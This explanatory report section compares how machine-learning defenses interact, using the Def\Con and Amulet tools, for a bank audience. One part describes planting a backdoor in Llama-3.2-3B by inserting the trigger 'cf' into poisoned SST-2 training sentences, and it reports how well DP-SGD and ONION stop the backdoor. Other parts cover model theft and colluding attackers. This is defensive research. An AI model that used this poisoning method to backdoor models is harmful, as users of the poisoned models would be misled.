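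Sharma and colleagues also found an effect that Def\Con's checks on pairs would miss. Outlier removal and a watermark, both applied before training, worked equally well in either order. Once they added adversarial training or backdoor removal after training, removing outliers first gave better results.

### Choosing defenses, order and cost

If Def\Con predicts a conflict or a test reveals one, the bank can look for a version of one defense that works differently or is applied at another stage. For example, Sharma and colleagues found that adversarial training conflicted with removing backdoors after training, but that removing outliers before training improved both protections. An evasion defense applied after training also left the fingerprint unharmed. Duddu and colleagues cite work by Thakkar and colleagues (2023) in which a watermark made from adversarial examples survived adversarial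 training because its perturbations were larger than those used in the training.

There is some evidence that developers can repair a conflict between defenses in a language model. *Defenses at Odds* reports that a later defense can reverse changes inside the model that an earlier defense depends on. A method called CTDR, designed to limit this, reduced the loss of earlier protection in all six conflicts the researchers tried it on, while keeping the later defense's gains.

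Duddu and colleagues advise applying defenses that replace or transform the whole dataset, such as private synthetic data, before any other defenses that act on the data. They also expect adjusting a finished model's decision thresholds for fairness to behave like pruning, which implies doing it before adding an output watermark. They tested neither suggestion, because the defenses involved did not work on their image datasets.

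The overheads of combined defenses add up. Changes to the data, training or parameters are made once and do not slow the finished model. Defenses that process each input or output delay every query.

Def\Con does not predict ordinary accuracy, so Duddu and colleagues suggest checking it separately. They call a combination viable if it is effective and its accuracy is not much below that of the less accurate defense alone. They report that every effective combination passed. They also name three combinations with reduced accuracy and say they had already flagged these as ineffective, but they had counted all three as compatible. The reductions are at most about a third of a percentage point. More importantly, an inaccurate model can pass this check. Pruning alone cut accuracy on UTKFace from 80 to 65 percent, so a combination that includes pruning could pass at 65 percent. The bank should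 also compare accuracy with that of an undefended model.

Def\Con also does not account for the relative importance of losses in different defenses. Duddu and colleagues note that a 5 percent loss in one defense may matter more than a 10 percent loss in another, and they leave that judgment to the practitioner.

The evidence is most limited for the kind of data a bank would use. When Duddu and colleagues tested census records, only four of their 11 defenses applied, which left two pairs to test: explanations with adversarial training, and explanations with fairness regularization. Def\Con correctly predicted that both pairs were compatible, but a rule that never predicts a conflict would also have been right about both.

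## Measuring a defense's side effects with Amulet

In the last step of Def\Con, a user has to know whether a defense reduces a particular risk, even if only as a side effect. Developers can measure this with Amulet by training a model with and without the defense, attacking both versions, and comparing the results.

Waheed and colleagues surveyed 11 existing libraries and found that most served a single field. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox was the most comprehensive for security, ML-Doctor for privacy and Fairlearn for fairness, but none had modules for all three. Ten of the 11 had an internally consistent interface, but the interfaces differed between libraries, which makes it hard to compare risks across them.

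Waheed and colleagues also judged that none of the 11 could measure unintended interactions. That seems too strict for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which they say includes adversarial training and covers some privacy risks. A user could probably use it to measure how adversarial training affects those risks. Amulet's clearer advantage is that it covers all eight risks through one interface.

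### Attacks, defenses and metrics

Amulet is organized by risk. Each risk has its own attacks, defenses and metrics:

| Risk | Attack | Defense | Main metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Small, damaging perturbations of the input | Adversarial training | Accuracy on perturbed inputs |
| Poisoning | Backdoors in images or text | Outlier removal; ONION (text only) | Backdoor success rate |
| Model theft | Training a copy on the model's answers | Fingerprint, watermark | Accuracy and fidelity of the copy |
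| Membership inference | Comparison with models trained with and without the record | DP-SGD | Share of training records found at a 1% false-alarm rate |
| Attribute inference | Guessing race or sex from the model's output | None | Accuracy of the guesses |
| Data reconstruction | Recovering the average record of a class | DP-SGD | Error of the reconstruction |
| Distribution inference | Comparison with models trained on different mixes of people | None | Accuracy of the guesses |
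| Discriminatory behavior | None needed | Adversarial debiasing | Differences in outcomes between groups |

Amulet has no defense designed for attribute inference or distribution inference, but users can still test how other defenses affect these risks. Its seven defenses and eight risks make 56 combinations, and in eight of these the defense is meant to reduce the risk. Waheed and colleagues report measurements for four of the other 48.

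Amulet is designed for breadth rather than depth, so it includes only one attack for most risks. Even if that attack works no better against a defended model than an undefended one, another attack might. For example, the reconstruction attack recovers only the average record of a class. A bank could use it to check whether outsiders can recover the average record of customers who defaulted, but not whether they can recover a particular customer's record.

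Amulet works with models built in PyTorch, a common machine-learning framework. The user gives the model and some settings to an attack or defense, runs it with one command, and passes the output to a metric. Poisoning attacks take a dataset instead of a model. A bank could convert its loan records to Amulet's dataset format and use them with any module that handles tables. The bank should not rely on the default settings, because Waheed and colleagues chose them for image networks.

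The command `pip install amuletml` installs the library, and Waheed and colleagues provide example scripts for each module. Version 0.6.0 has an optional extra for language models. Duddu's publication list records a technology transfer to Intel.

### The measuring procedure

Suppose the bank wants to know whether adversarial training makes it easier to find out whose loans trained its model. It would take these steps:

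1. Train a baseline model without the defense.
2. Train a second model on the same data with adversarial training.
3. Confirm that the defense works, by checking that the second model is more accurate on perturbed inputs.
4. Run the same membership inference attack on both models.
5. Repeat the whole process with different random seeds. Waheed and colleagues used five runs for their language model and ten for the other experiments.
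6. Compare the averages.

For the last step, Waheed and colleagues generally treat a change as insignificant if it is smaller than 5 percentage points or within one standard error, which measures how uncertain an average is because of variation between runs. One standard error is a weak test, because the averages of two equally vulnerable models, if equally uncertain, would still differ by more than that about half the time. In practice, the 5-point minimum excludes more noise than the standard-error test does.

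That minimum does not suit every metric. Waheed and colleagues found that a well-trained model of celebrity faces was not susceptible to membership inference, so they deliberately overfitted one to test the attack. The stronger version of the attack still found only 2.7 percent of the training records at a 1 percent false-alarm rate, where guessing would find 1 percent. A defense could triple that figure to about 8 percent, and the increase would barely exceed the minimum. For rare but serious leaks, the bank should also look at the relative change.

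The bank also needs its own baseline, because results depend heavily on the task. When Waheed and colleagues stole models trained to recognize one facial attribute, the copies agreed with the originals about 95 percent of the time. An earlier study used the same photographs but combined three attributes into eight classes, and its copies agreed 81 percent of the time. That gap is much larger than the effects of most defenses in Waheed and colleagues' experiments.

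### DP-SGD and backdoors in a language model

The most informative of the four measurements shows how DP-SGD affects poisoning. Waheed and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on SST-2, a standard dataset, to classify sentences from movie reviews as positive or negative. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. The results therefore concern a backdoor planted while adapting a language model, not while training one from scratch.

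To plant the backdoor, they inserted the meaningless string "cf" at a random position in some training sentences and gave those sentences a label of the attacker's choice. They then measured how often the finished model gave that label to test sentences containing "cf". The training set had 67,349 sentences, and they varied how many of them they poisoned:

| Poisoned sentences | No defense | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | DP-SGD, ε = 1 |
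|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (0.01%) | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 (0.1%) | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 (1%) | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 (5%) | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

With 67 poisoned sentences, DP-SGD practically eliminated the backdoor. The attack still worked 2 to 4 percent of the time, but ordinary mistakes could account for that, since a model trained on clean data mislabeled about 4 percent of sentences. With 673 poisoned sentences, the attack worked about half the time despite DP-SGD, and with 3,367, DP-SGD made almost no difference. Six poisoned sentences were too few for a reliable attack even without a defense.

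Testing at only one of these poisoning rates would have been misleading, because DP-SGD looks like an excellent defense against backdoors at 0.1 percent and useless at 5 percent. If one supplier provides 5 percent of the bank's records, the bank should test at that rate and at lower ones.

The stricter privacy budget reduced accuracy much more. The model trained on clean data without DP-SGD was 95.8 percent accurate. Accuracy fell by at most 2.0 points at ε = 8 and by up to 7.6 points at ε = 1. With 67 poisoned sentences, the bank would lose about four more points of accuracy under the stricter budget, while backdoor success would fall only from 3.6 to 2.0 percent. The stricter budget may still be worthwhile for privacy.

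Waheed and colleagues attribute the pattern to group privacy, meaning that the limit DP-SGD sets on each record's influence protects less against larger groups of records. The limit can suppress the effect of a few dozen poisoned sentences, but several thousand push the model in the same direction, much as the marked images did in Szyller and Asokan's data watermark.

They support this with a bound from Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019). If C is the attack's cost, meaning how far the result falls short of what the attacker wants, then reducing C by a factor of τ requires changing at least

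k ≥ (1/ε) · ln τ

records. This fits the direction of the results but does not account for their size. Take C to be the attack's failure rate. To cut it from 98 to 1 percent, a factor of 98, the bound requires only five records at ε = 1 (ln 98 ≈ 4.6) and one at ε = 8. It therefore does not rule out a successful attack with 67 records. The protection that Waheed and colleagues measured there is a result for this particular attack, and a better-designed one might succeed.

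Waheed and colleagues also cite two earlier studies that give reason for caution. Jagielski and Oprea (2021) found that private models can be more susceptible to poisoning than undefended ones, and Hong and colleagues (2020) attributed the benefit of DP-SGD to clipping alone. Neither study tested backdoors in a large language model.

The experiment also suggests a limit to Def\Con's prediction that DP-SGD will weaken a backdoor watermark, because the effect depended on how many records carried the pattern. The model watermark that failed under DP-SGD used only 100 images. A watermark that put a single pattern on thousands of records might survive.

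Waheed and colleagues ran the same backdoor against ONION, a defense meant to stop it. ONION deletes words that a language model flags as out of place, both from the training data and from the inputs to the finished model. It reduced backdoor success to between 7 and 8 percent at every poisoning rate, including 5 percent, and lowered accuracy by about two points. It removed the string "cf" from every test sentence that contained it, so the remaining successes are presumably ordinary mistakes. However, a trigger made of ordinary words would probably be harder to find than a meaningless string like "cf".

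### Adversarial training and attribute inference

The other three measurements used small networks on images and census records. In the first, Waheed and colleagues tested whether adversarial training makes it easier to infer a person's race or sex. They raised the limit on the perturbations used in training from 0.01 to 0.1.

On census data, the defense at the highest limit raised accuracy on perturbed inputs from 21 to 76 percent. The attack improved only slightly, from 59 to 61 percent for race and from 65 to 67 percent for sex, where guessing would give 50 percent.

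On LFW, a collection of face photographs, accuracy at inferring race rose from 67 to 72 percent at a limit of 0.06, then fell to 68 percent at 0.1. The rise is just over 5 points, but its uncertainty is nearly as large. Accuracy at inferring sex fell slightly. The defense had largely failed by then, with the defended model correct on only 33 percent of perturbed images. Waheed and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell whether adversarial training affects attribute inference, though the census results suggest that any effect on similar data is small.

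### Adversarial training and model theft

Waheed and colleagues next stole adversarially trained models by training copies on the models' outputs. On three of the four datasets, the copies' fidelity rose steadily as the perturbation limit increased. The researchers suggest that adversarial training may make models easier to steal because it produces more predictable decision boundaries.

Their results do not establish this, because they give no fidelity for copies of undefended models. They compare adversarially trained models only with each other. Their separate study of outlier removal does include undefended models, with similar ordinary accuracy where both studies report it. The two setups may differ in other ways, but this is the closest available comparison:

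| Dataset | Undefended | Limit 0.01 | Limit 0.03 | Limit 0.05 | Limit 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 99.1% | about 95% | 96.4% | 97.0% | 98.3% |
| LFW | 94.6% | 87.9% | 89.1% | 90.7% | 99.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.9% | 92.4% | 94.8% | 95.8% | 96.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.5% | 83.9% | 79.2% | 78.9% | 86.8% |

On census data, copies of adversarially trained models were less faithful than copies of undefended ones at every limit. On CIFAR-10, they were less faithful at three limits and about the same at the fourth. On Fashion-MNIST, fidelity was up to 3.3 points higher, which is below the 5-point threshold.

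Only LFW at the highest limit exceeds the threshold, and there the original model's accuracy had fallen from 83 to 66 percent. These figures are what one would expect if the model gave nearly everyone the same answer, which would make it very easy to copy. In that case, the result would come from failed training rather than from robustness.

Correct fidelity, which Waheed and colleagues define here as how often the two models are right when they agree, fell from 88 to 67 percent on CIFAR-10 as the limit increased. It fell mostly because the original model became less accurate. The thief's copy was almost as accurate as the original, so it was a faithful copy.

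*Careful What You Wish For* (2022) provides better evidence for the effect because it directly compared theft from adversarially trained and normally trained models. Copies of the adversarially trained models were up to 1.2 times as accurate and agreed with the originals up to 1.2 times as often, and the thief needed fewer queries to make them. These copies also inherited much of the originals' robustness. A bank that uses adversarial training should therefore measure the risk of theft by comparing its model with an undefended version.

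### Outlier removal and model theft

In the last study, Waheed and colleagues removed 10 to 40 percent of the training records, retrained the model, and stole it. They chose the records by their Shapley values, which estimate how much each record contributes to correct predictions on other data.

Removing 40 percent barely changed fidelity on census data (99.1 to 99.0 percent) or LFW (94.6 to 93.5 percent). Fidelity fell by about three points on CIFAR-10 and four on Fashion-MNIST. All these changes are below the threshold, and Waheed and colleagues conclude that outlier removal does not meaningfully affect model theft.

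However, the defense reduced accuracy considerably. On CIFAR-10, removing just 10 percent of records lowered it from 84 to 75 percent. Waheed and colleagues say in one place that they removed the least influential records and in another that they removed the most influential. The loss of accuracy suggests that many of the removed records were useful. They also do not report whether the removal protected against poisoning, so the study omits the third step of the procedure. The study shows that discarding this data had little effect on theft, but a version of outlier removal that works as intended might behave differently.

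### Limits of the measurements

Amulet cannot yet combine two defenses that act during training, such as adversarial training and DP-SGD, so the bank could not use it to check Def\Con's prediction that these two conflict. Waheed and colleagues say combinations of defenses in general remain difficult to study with Amulet, whereas Landseer runs them automatically.

Most of the tests used small image networks, and the language-model study covers one model, one dataset and one kind of backdoor. The census data is most like a bank's loan records. None of the three studies that used it found an effect of 5 points on that data, though one of them lacked a proper baseline.

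Amulet also tests each risk separately, which assumes that attackers don't help each other. The group's earlier work made the same assumption, according to the Secure Systems Group's *Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2026). In the paper of the same name, Duddu and colleagues drop this assumption and show that attackers can use the results of one attack in another. In one experiment, an attacker tried to tell whether a model's training data was 45 or 55 percent male. The attacker was right 70 percent of the time with independently trained comparison models, and 99 percent of the time with copies stolen from the target. Poisoning models, however, made them harder to steal.

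Testing one risk at a time can therefore underestimate the harm. If a defense made the bank's model easier to copy, it could also expose statistics about the bank's customers, even if a separate test of distribution inference showed no change. To check for this, the bank could first steal a copy of each model and then attempt distribution inference using the copies.
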